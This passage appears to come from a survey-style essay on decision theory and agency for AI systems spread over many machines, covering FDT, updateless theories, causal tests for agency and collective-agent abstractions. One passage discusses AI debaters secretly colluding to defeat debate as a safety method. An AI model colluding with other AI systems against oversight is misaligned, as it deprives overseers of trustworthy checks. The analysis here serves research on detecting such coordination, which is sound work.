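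Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) uses Newcomb's problem to show what this means for the boundary between agent and environment. A predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box. The agent can take only that box, or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. The predictor put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the thousand. In Nesov's version, a program agent() makes the choice and a program agent2() makes the prediction. The two are known to return the same result, although their code may look nothing alike.

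A modeller who searches the world program for calls to agent() finds only one, where the agent takes the boxes. If that call becomes the action node, the agent appears to control the thousand dollars but not the million. Nesov concludes that the problem statement shouldn't list what depends on the agent, which in his words is initially "nowhere and everywhere". The agent should work out what depends on it from its own program and the world program, by proving that the world returns 1,000,000 if agent() takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both.

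An agent spread over many machines has to infer its boundary. Its choice covers a server on another continent if it can prove that the server's output will match its own, but not a machine in the next rack that runs unrelated software. An agent usually can't prove this about real software on real hardware, so if it relied on such proofs, it would treat many of its own copies as part of the environment. A commenter on Nesov's post said that complicated worlds require a proof system for uncertain proofs.

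### Mechanism nodes

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows the difference between choosing an action and choosing a program in a single graph by adding mechanism nodes. Each ordinary variable V gets an extra parent, Ṽ, whose value fixes how V depends on its other parents. If D is an agent's decision, D̃ is its decision rule, or policy.

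Suppose the agent faces a twin whose decision is T, and let S be the source code that both share. One graph treats D̃ as a physical fact about the agent's own machine:

D ← D̃ ← S → T̃ → T

Intervening on D̃ cuts the arrow from S, so the agent's decision changes and the twin's does not. The other graph treats D̃ as a fact about how the source code behaves wherever it runs:

D ← D̃ → T̃ → T

Intervening on D̃ now changes both decisions. MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to classify six decision theories. "Updateless" theories evaluate a policy without conditioning on what the agent has observed, and the others evaluate an action given the observation. The table also covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. In this version, the predictor put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would leave the thousand behind on seeing the million.

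| Theory | What it calculates | Kind of graph | Dilemma with a twin | Agent sees the million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U \| D = d, observation] | Either | Cooperate | Take both boxes |
| CDT | E[U \| do(D = d), observation] | Physical | Defect | Take both boxes |
| Updateful FDT | E[U \| do(D = d), observation] | Logical | Cooperate | Take both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | E[U \| D̃ = d̃] | Either | Cooperate | Leave the thousand |
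| Updateless CDT | E[U \| do(D̃ = d̃)] | Physical | Defect | Leave the thousand |
| FDT | E[U \| do(D̃ = d̃)] | Logical | Cooperate | Leave the thousand |

Updateless CDT defects against the twin, so choosing a policy instead of an action isn't enough to make copies cooperate. The policy must also be a variable that the other machine's behaviour depends on. A more ordinary causal theory could meet this condition if the copies come from one installation file, since changing that file before it is copied would change both machines by purely physical means. The node S represents that file, and CDT applied to S would cooperate. But when the copies deliberate, the file lies in their past, so they can't change it. Barnett defends a causal theory that intervenes on policies in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, and so has to discuss what a policy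 is and where it is located in time.

Ignoring observations can harm a particular machine. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an example with two boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left is free. A predictor has simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if it foresaw that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent finds a note saying that the predictor foresaw Right and put the bomb in Left. An agent that follows functional decision theory still takes Left and burns to death, because a program that takes Left saves $100 in nearly every case. MacAskill objects that an agent certain of each option's outcome should take the best one.

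How bad this looks depends partly on whose outcomes the agent values. An operator with a vast number of machines might accept losing one in a trillion trillion to save $100 on each of the others, but MacAskill's agent cares about its own survival and knows it is the unlucky one. Schwarz calls FDT's advice in a similar blackmail case insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

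### Copies that cannot tell which machine they are on

Some copies don't know where they are running. Economists have studied a closely related problem, the absent-minded driver, since Piccione and Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. An equivalent problem arises if a job passes through two machines with identical software, each of which can stop the job or send it on.

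Since the driver cannot tell the exits apart, the same rule must apply at both. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. A driver who continues with probability q earns, on average,

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

A puzzle appears when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. If q is 2/3, two trips in three reach the second exit, so the driver is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Suppose the driver keeps these probabilities and looks for the best rule r to use from now on:

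(3/5)(4r − 3r²) + (2/5)(4 − 3r)

This is 1.6 at r = 2/3 and 1.8 at r = 1/3, but a driver who always used 1/3 would earn only 1 per trip. The calculation favors switching to 1/3 because it changes r at both exits but keeps the probability of being at the second fixed at 2/5, even though that probability depends on r at the first.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend varying only the choice at the present exit and treating the choice at the other as given. If the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, continuing now is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6. Leaving now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the original plan. One can vary either a single machine's choice, using its beliefs about which machine it is, or the program over the whole trip. Both methods support q = 2/3, but mixing them creates a conflict with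 the original plan.

The system can also do better if each copy of the program can tell which machine it is running on. Suppose two copies face two tasks, each worth 1 to the system if at least one copy does it. If the copies are deterministic and have the same inputs, they choose the same task and the total is 1. If each copy independently picks the first task with probability r, the average total is 1 + 2r(1 − r), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at r = 1/2. If the machines are numbered 1 and 2 and each copy can read its machine's number, the program can assign a different task to each, for a total of 2. The gain grows with the number of machines. Ten copies that choose among ten tasks at random complete about 6.5 of them on average, whereas numbered copies can complete all ten.

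Dai's original rule can miss this solution because it chooses the output for each input separately. The best output for machine 1 depends on what the program does for machine 2, and the reverse. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that chooses the whole mapping f from inputs to outputs by maximising

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. For the two tasks there are four mappings. Two send both machines to the same task and earn 1, and two divide the tasks and earn 2. The copies need the same way of breaking the tie between the last two, which identical programs will have. Once each machine's number is part of its input, a program-level decision has all the options of a joint decision.

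### Near-copies and changed programs

In practice, copies may differ in their inputs, their random choices or their code. Soares and Fallenstein say that one should cooperate even with an opponent that is guaranteed to take the same action only 90% of the time. With their payoffs, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The two choices are worth the same when the opponent takes the same action 75% of the time.

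That rate has to measure how much one program's action depends on the other's. Suppose two unrelated programs each cooperate at random 95% of the time. Their actions match in about 90% of games, but a change in one makes no difference to the other. Against such an opponent, cooperating earns 1.9 on average and defecting earns 2.9.

If machine A's scale reads 4.1 kg and machine B's reads 4.2 kg, FDT's formula uses a different variable for each machine. Intervening on one variable does not necessarily change the other. If it doesn't, B counts as part of A's environment again. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, which can make a difference in some problems with several agents. But a program with two options and twenty possible readings has more than a million policies. Rounding the readings reduces the number of policies, though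 4.49 and 4.51 may still round to different values.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both copies cooperate with probability c, each earns 1 + c on average whether they draw independently or from the same random seed, so the best program always cooperates. For the two tasks, independent draws raise the average from 1 to 1.5, but a shared seed makes the copies' actions match, which brings it back to 1. A program-level decision therefore needs a model of where the randomness comes from. MacDermott and colleagues suggest modelling a random policy as a deterministic one that observes a source of randomness, which makes the random draws another kind of input.

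**Altered weights.** A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a developer changes one copy's weights slightly, it is no longer strictly the same program, but Dai's logical consequences still include its output if that output must match the original's on the input in question. Observing that the two programs agree does not establish this, so finding the program-level decision requires knowing why they agree. Suppose the developer has trained the altered copy to cooperate unconditionally, while the original still weighs its options. Both might cooperate in every test, but the altered copy would still cooperate if the original defected, so the original would earn 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

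### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which machines run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and vice versa. If the minus sign means the same on both, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses its sign. If a minus sign marks a positive number on the foreign one, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He says the choice between these readings is arbitrary, so FDT's advice is indeterminate whenever it depends on whether another system runs the agent's algorithm.

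A defender can answer that FDT needs only dependence, which is weaker than sameness. Under either reading, the answer on the first calculator determines what the second one displays. Similarly, suppose copy B in the Prisoner's Dilemma has its wires crossed, so the output that makes A cooperate makes B defect. If A cares only about its own payoff, it gets 0 from that output and 3 from the other. A can choose between these payoffs without settling whether B runs "the same" program, because relabelling B's outputs doesn't change what B physically does.

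MacAskill expects his problem to affect dependence as well. On most accounts of computation, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping matches its physical states to the algorithm's steps, and there can be many such mappings. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of them. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers answers a similar worry by requiring the mapping to hold for other inputs and states as well as those that actually occur. This excludes most accidental matches but may leave more than one mapping.

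When an engineer has set up the machines from a common file, the intended mapping is usually clear, so the objection has little practical force. It matters more for systems with separate origins. MacAskill describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. This predictor can do better than chance without running anything like the agent's algorithm. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could recommend taking both boxes in this case. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

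He also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. One could turn a mere statistical regularity into a predictor in many tiny steps, and at some step the advice would switch from taking both boxes to taking one. A switch alone is not strange, since the advice in the Prisoner's Dilemma also changes when the near-copy's reliability passes 75%. The objection is stronger if dependence is all or nothing, because a tiny physical change could then create complete dependence where there was none. A theory with degrees of dependence could avoid this, but it would need a way to measure them.

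Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* (2017) concerns agents that are uncertain which of several similar agents they are. It describes "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that are true if the agents believe them. If both machines in the Prisoner's Dilemma believe that their choices will match, each compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates, so their choices do match. The machines do not need the same code, but each must know, or have been promised, that the other reasons in this way.

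### Supposing that a fixed program had a different output

If a deterministic program outputs "lift" on a given input, it is mathematically necessary that it does so. FDT requires considering what would happen if it output "hold", which is impossible in the same way as 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible. MacAskill says that when he imagines the sum being false, he imagines a world with radically different laws of nature, which would not help anyone decide whether to lift a tray.

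Schwarz raises more specific worries. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible to refute it, and they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the program output "hold", the tray would stay where it is and would also reach its shelf. If the agent keeps its basic arithmetic while supposing the falsehood, its probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. It is also unclear how much else the supposition changes. If it changes the program's output on a different input, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

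The supposition can also extend to systems the agent would not regard as copies of itself. In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes his father used FDT to make the same choice. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so FDT recommends having children. A machine could face the same problem if its predecessor used the same procedure to decide whether to launch it.

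Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to make only a narrow range of suppositions about how predictors and copies would respond. Their formula avoids the general problem by taking the dependence graph as given, but they say it is not yet clear how to construct such a graph or whether Pearl's framework can do it satisfactorily.

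Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose something possible, such as being the kind of agent that chooses to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, the agent must also imagine that everyone predicting its actual function makes a different prediction, which raises the original difficulty again. With two machines, the corresponding question is whether "I am the kind of agent that holds" applies to one machine or both.

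Nesov's proofs partly solve the problem. An agent that has not yet worked out what it will do can reason from "agent() returns 2" without reaching a contradiction, even if agent() will return 1. But if it proves too early that it will not return 2, it can prove that returning 2 would have any result at all, which makes its comparison of options worthless. One remedy proposed in the discussion of his post was a rule that the agent takes any action it proves it will not take. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will then never find such a proof. The rule protects the method in simple worlds where everything relevant can be proved, but most decisions involve uncertainty.

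MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can learn the information CDT requires by assigning actions at random to similar agents, and the information EDT requires by watching what such agents do, but that no comparable procedure exists for FDT, even in principle. They suggest updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute, because it requires only the observed association between policies and outcomes and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. An engineer who controls the machines running the copies can come close to an experiment for FDT by installing different programs on whole groups of machines and comparing the results, though this measures the effect of changing the file, not the effect of a program reaching a different conclusion.

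### Which computations the universe runs

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy tries to build the missing connection between programs and physics into the agent's beliefs. An agent's hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform derives from this which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if, according to the hypothesis, its physical state depends on the computation's output. By this test, a machine that displays 7336 because it added the numbers is running the addition, unlike a rock that has 7336 painted on it by chance.

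The agent's own program is one of the computations the universe can run, and it has no special location. To evaluate a policy, the agent considers hypotheses in which its source code behaves according to that policy and works out what else the universe would then run. The modeller never has to mark some hardware as the agent. The theory represents whether a computation runs but not how many times, so two machines that run the same program on the same inputs count once by default. "Infra-Bayesian" means that a hypothesis can express uncertainty by allowing a set of probability distributions, and that the agent judges each policy by the worst of them.

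This addresses MacAskill's question about which algorithm a physical system runs, but the answer depends on the agent's hypothesis about how physics relates to computation. Two agents with different hypotheses could disagree about whether a distant server runs their program.

The theory also requires an agent's utility function to be monotonic, meaning that running an additional computation can never lower utility. This is because the bridge transform can establish that certain computations are running but never rules out further ones. An agent that disliked some computation and always assumed the worst case would have to assume that the computation was running whatever the agent did, so the dislike could not guide its choices.

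This is a serious limitation, because many people think some computations would be bad in themselves, such as a detailed simulation of a person in pain. An agent spread over many machines might want a runaway copy to stop. Under monotonicity, it could stop the copy to free hardware for something more valuable, but it could not treat the copy's running as bad in itself.

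## Testing whether many parts form one agent

The program-level approach starts with a program and looks for the machines it controls. Researchers have also started with the parts of a system and looked for an agent among them. They change how some parts work and watch whether the others adapt. Such experiments might show whether several machines are one decision-maker or many, without researchers having to assume the answer first.

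### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

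Laurent Orseau and others earlier proposed calling something an agent if describing it as pursuing an objective makes the description of its behaviour much shorter. Kenton and colleagues object that this test considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. The test also cannot help with a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the full description of its behaviour is already very short.

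Some systems are agents only if one includes whatever made them. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps working as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But a designer who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designer together are an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning stays fixed after training, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

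Language models are harder to classify because their weights are fixed during use, yet they may act differently when a user describes a changed situation in the prompt. This counts as adapting their policy only if the modeller treats the prompt as part of what sets the policy, rather than as an ordinary observation.

### From experiments to decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not:

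D → X → U

The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right and 0.3 if it goes left, so it goes right. The graph also has three mechanism nodes, which represent the rules that govern the ordinary variables. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ sets p, and Ũ sets q.

Experimenters can intervene on a mechanism or on an ordinary variable. Suppose they put the mouse in the middle square many times, and it learns from earlier trials. They intervene on a mechanism if they change the ice or the usual place of the cheese on every trial, so that the mouse has a chance to adapt. They intervene on an ordinary variable if, for example, they move the mouse to the left square on one trial after it has finished learning, too late for it to adapt.

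The procedure then has four steps:

1. Hold all variables fixed except two, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 makes left the better choice, and so does changing p from 0.75 to 0.25. D̃ therefore receives an arrow from Ũ and another from X̃.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the variable at its source no longer affects anything else. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, so the arrow from X̃ fails this check. U affects nothing else in the graph, so the arrow from Ũ passes.
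3. Check whether the response stops when the mouse's own choice no longer affects anything. If it does, the mouse was responding for the sake of those effects. An arrow that passes both checks is "terminal".
4. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and as a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities that are linked by a chain of terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

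D is therefore a decision, U is a utility, and X is only a means to U. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent responds optimally in every situation and that the experimenters can make each variable depend on its parents in any way they like.

The experimenters must also choose the variables beforehand. If they leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. A commenter on the online summary by Kenton and colleagues noted that people can change their policy after a single event, so there may be no clear line between ordinary variables and mechanisms. Networked machines raise the same problem, because a single message can install a new program.

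### Two machines with one goal

In the tray example, each machine would change its decision rule if the reward for lifting changed, but only while its own output affected the tray. The graph therefore has a terminal arrow from Ũ to each machine's mechanism. These arrows link the two outputs, so the procedure assigns both to a single agent.

The procedure would treat even the machines stuck on Y as one agent, because they share a utility, however badly they coordinated. Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in a game where a robot helps a human without directly observing what the human wants. The robot and the human have the same utility, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, which arises because the game violates their assumption that, in effect, separate agents have separate utilities. They suggest that a further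 condition on how the decision rules depend on each other might distinguish such agents.

The procedure groups decisions by the goal they serve. A joint decision requires something that could set both machines' outputs together, but the procedure does not check for it.

The procedure can also overlook an agent. Suppose machine A's output affects only B's reward, while B's output affects A's reward. If the experimenters hold B's rule fixed, A cannot affect its own reward, so the procedure classifies A's output as a chance event. But when B can adapt to A's rule, A's choice of rule may greatly affect its own reward.

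### One agent in a simpler model

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond propose testing whether treating a group as one rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour, as people assume when they talk about what a country wants. The result depends on how well the parts act together.

The test compares two causal models. A detailed model has variables V for the separate parts, and a simple model has fewer variables, V*. A function τ translates values of V into values of V*, for example by turning "A lifts" and "B lifts" into the single action "both lift". Another function, ω, translates interventions on the detailed model's mechanisms into interventions on the simple model's mechanisms. The simple model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one if

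P_{S(M̃; ỹ)}(τ(V)) = P_{S(M̃*; ω(ỹ))}(V*)

for every intervention ỹ that ω can translate, including no intervention at all. M̃ and M̃* are the two models' mechanisms. S stands for the solutions, which are the ways all the mechanisms can settle so that each is a proper response to the others.

The left-hand side is the result of intervening on the parts, letting them settle and then translating the outcome. The right-hand side is the result of translating the intervention first and then applying it to the simple model. If there are several solutions, each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must be the same. The group is a collective agent if a valid simple model represents it as one decision-maker that responds rationally to some utility. "Rationally" usually means that the decision-maker's rule is a best response, meaning it maximises expected utility given all the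 other mechanisms.

In one example, two machines share a utility with the same payoffs as in the tray case. If each machine makes a best response to the other, the detailed model has two solutions, "both lift" and "both hold". A single agent controlling both outputs would have only one, "both lift". The equation therefore fails, and the pair is not a collective agent of this kind, although the earlier procedure would assign both outputs to one agent.

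Jørgensen and colleagues then have each machine assume that the other will make a best response to whatever it does. Both machines lift, and the single-agent model becomes valid. The goals and payoffs have not changed, so whether the machines form one agent depends partly on their decision procedure. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the effect of different decision theories to future work.

We can partly answer this for copies that decide at the program level. Two identical copies both lift, as a single agent would. But the equation must also hold when the payoffs change. If the reward requires one machine to lift and the other to hold, deterministic copies with the same inputs cannot earn it, but a single agent that can choose any of the four combinations could. The copies therefore pass the test only as an agent with two options, "both lift" and "both hold". If each copy can read its machine's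 number, the agent can have all four options.

### An actor and a critic

The actor-critic design shows how a group can pursue a goal that none of its parts has. The actor chooses action 0 or 1, and the critic publishes a prediction of the reward for each. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is highest when that prediction matches the actual reward. The two together pursue high reward, although neither is maximising the reward itself.

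Suppose the action leads to one of two states. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. A reward of 1 follows with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.8 in state 1. The critic's best predictions are

- action 0: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38
- action 1: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

so the actor takes action 1. If the two states swap their reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.62 and 0.26, and the actor takes action 0. In both cases it takes the action with the higher expected reward.

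When Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to the detailed graph, they find two agents with different utilities. The critic's rule responds to changes in how actions lead to states, but the actor's rule does not as long as the critic's predictions stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues had only suggested a coarser model, in which a single agent maximises expected reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is valid. This model keeps the action, the state and the reward but leaves out the critic. For every setting of the state and reward probabilities, its agent takes the same action as the actor in the detailed model.

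The proof assumes that the critic predicts perfectly. It also covers only interventions that the simple model can represent, which excludes replacing the critic. If a fault made the critic overrate action 0, the actor would follow the critic, and the system would no longer maximise reward. An engineer with only the simple model could not describe what had gone wrong. A valid single-agent model of a system spread over several machines may therefore predict how the whole system responds to changes in its surroundings, but not what happens when one machine fails.

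### Parts that cannot adapt

Knowing that a group cannot form an agent would be useful for safety. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind in their Proposition 16, but it requires a definition of agency that not everything satisfies. If a utility function is constant, every action is equally good, so anything, including the rock, responds rationally to it. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that responds differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

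This definition excludes the rock but still seems too broad. If an administrator rewrites a machine's program whenever the climate changes, the machine's responses change too. A constant utility makes every one of those responses rational, so the machine meets the definition. A modeller has to rule out such utilities separately because they predict nothing. The procedure of Kenton and colleagues would not classify the machine as an agent, because the administrator would go on rewriting the program even if the machine's output affected nothing.

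Proposition 16 concerns a variable in the simple model that might be a collective agent. It says that the variable is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction, meaning that it is valid and that every setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the parts.
- The translation from the detailed model never merges different inputs to the group into one.
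- The rule of each part in the group stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

Because the abstraction is strong, interventions on the detailed model can produce any two settings of the simple model's other mechanisms. The parts follow the same rules under both settings, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. This remains true after translation into the simple model because no inputs have been merged. The group's responses are therefore the same under every setting, so it can't be a non-trivial agent, whose responses must vary with those settings.

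Two thermostats show why the inputs matter. Each turns on a heater when its own room is below 18 degrees, but the simple model includes only the average temperature. Neither heater is on when both rooms are at 18, but one is on when the rooms are at 16 and 20, even though the average is the same. If the weather made the room temperatures less equal, the pair would therefore seem to respond differently to an average of 18, although neither thermostat had changed its rule.

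Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate may fail if the systems secretly cooperate. Proposition 16 itself would give limited reassurance, because it applies only to debaters whose rules never respond to changes elsewhere, and a debater could easily adapt to its situation without colluding with anyone.

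### Countries as single agents

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a single-agent model can approximate a group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c has the utility

a_ci q_c − b_ci q_c² − d_ci Q²

where q_c is the country's pollution, Q is the total for all countries, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The researchers intervened by reducing citizens' benefit from pollution, a, as a tax or a campaign might. They then computed the pollution levels at which no citizen could gain by voting differently.

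The simple model has five players, one per country, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 others. The baseline ignored the changes and always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

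| Voting rule | How it sets pollution | Error of five-agent model | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Maximises the citizens' total utility, with payments that make honest reporting worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | Takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | Follows one citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result was predictable because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of exactly the form assumed for a country. The five-agent model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error comes from the network's training. The median voting result is more informative because nobody had a formula for the outcome. The model's error there was 88.6% below the baseline.

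However, a low error is weaker evidence of agency than it looks. In the five-player equilibrium, each country's pollution is

q_c = α_c / 2 − δ_c Q

where α_c measures how much the country wants to pollute and δ_c how much it minds the total. The researchers estimated δ_c separately, and the network set α_c. Whatever five pollution levels a vote produces, setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) makes them an equilibrium. The network could also use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each country's α_c, including those of foreigners. In principle, it could therefore reproduce any rule that turns preferences into definite pollution levels, even one that looked nothing like rational choice. A stricter test would set each country's α_c from its own citizens' preferences alone. The baseline is also weak, and a network that predicted pollution directly, with no agents in the model, might have done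 as well.

The failure with random dictators is hard to interpret too. Pollution depends on who is chosen, and the network has no information about that choice, so no single prediction could be accurate. Once someone is chosen, the country behaves exactly like a rational agent, but a different one each time. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows that one can measure how well a single-agent model fits, but not that countries that vote by median are agents.

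### Information that only the group carries

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a statistical approach that needs no model of anyone's goals. It looks for synergy, which is information that several parts carry together but none carries alone. In an earlier example, a hidden bit recorded whether two machines' readings differed, and all the information about that bit was synergistic. If each machine had a copy of the bit instead, all the information would be redundant.

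In general, the information that two sources carry about a target divides into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Standard information theory provides only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must also choose a definition of redundancy. No definition suits every purpose, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026).

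In Riedl's experiment, groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents played a guessing game. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the size of their group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten corrected their guesses in the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they had to respond differently from one another.

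There were 200 groups in each of three conditions. Some agents got only the rules, some also got a persona with a name, occupation and personality, and some got a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of Riedl's measures was

I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

where V_t is the group's error in round t and X_{k,t} is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. A positive value means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even after adding up what each guess predicts. Redundancy lowers the value, because the sum counts the same information once for every agent that carries it.

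Only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. Combining the groups gave much stronger evidence of synergy. After correction for bias, the typical value was above zero for groups given only the rules (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶), those given personas (p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷) and those given the added instruction (p = 0.02). The test therefore supports a claim about these groups in general, but it could rarely identify synergy in a particular group.

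The conditions differed more clearly when Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The guesses had essentially no predictive value in groups given only the rules or given personas, but clear predictive value in groups whose agents had been told to think about each other (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Riedl describes this as a change from a collection of individuals to a collective group. But three agents' guesses predicted the error no better than those of the best pair among them, so the groups seem to have become steadier because their members aligned with the same feedback, without any more complex organisation.

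The groups' success rates at the game did not differ significantly between conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while groups using the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting the target. Riedl notes that these results come from a single task, and that synergy also arises in very simple systems, such as models of contagion.

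Synergy is thus evidence that parts interact, but parts can interact without forming one agent. The test does not check whether the group would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. An agent made of several machines also does not need to have synergy. Riedl and Rosas point out that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. When the purchasing program's protocol works, its five replicas hold the same record, so any one of them predicts the system's next purchase as well as all five do. They would show no synergy, although they are among the clearest examples of many machines acting as one.

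### Machines that share one set of weights

Copies also make the causal tests harder to apply. These tests give every ordinary variable its own mechanism, and their experiments change one mechanism while holding others fixed. The mechanisms may respond to each other, as the mouse's rule responds to the ice, but an experimenter must be able to set each one separately. If machines A and B load the same file of weights, that file determines both of their rules, so editing the file changes both.

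Suppose A and B are the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with its own payoff. Following Kenton and colleagues, an experimenter fixes B's rule at "cooperate" and varies A's payoffs. With the usual payoffs, A defects because it gets 3 instead of 2. If the reward for defecting alone falls to 1, A cooperates. A's rule therefore responds to A's payoffs, and by the same reasoning B's rule responds to B's, so the procedure finds two agents. But this experiment requires that someone can program A and B separately. If they share weights, fixing B's rule also fixes A's.

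The modeller could instead treat the weights as one mechanism and the two outputs as one variable. If training then adjusts the weights in response to both machines' payoffs, the procedure finds one agent with two utilities. In each case, the modeller decides whether the parts form one agent by separating or merging the outputs before any experiment.

Jørgensen and colleagues address a similar problem with goals. Suppose one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer. If each agent's utility were a separate variable in the graph, the two variables would be related logically rather than causally, and nobody could change one without changing the other. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by treating utilities as functions of the variables in the graph. They have no similar method for policies, and they leave mechanisms that are not independent to future work.

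Changing the prompts partly gets around the problem. Riedl's ten agents all ran on the same model, yet giving them different personas made their behaviour more distinct. If the prompt counts as part of an instance's rule, an experimenter can change only one instance's rule and see whether the others adapt. This tests only what the prompt controls. A disposition that comes from the weights is the same in every instance, so changing prompts cannot show how the group would behave if only one instance lacked it.

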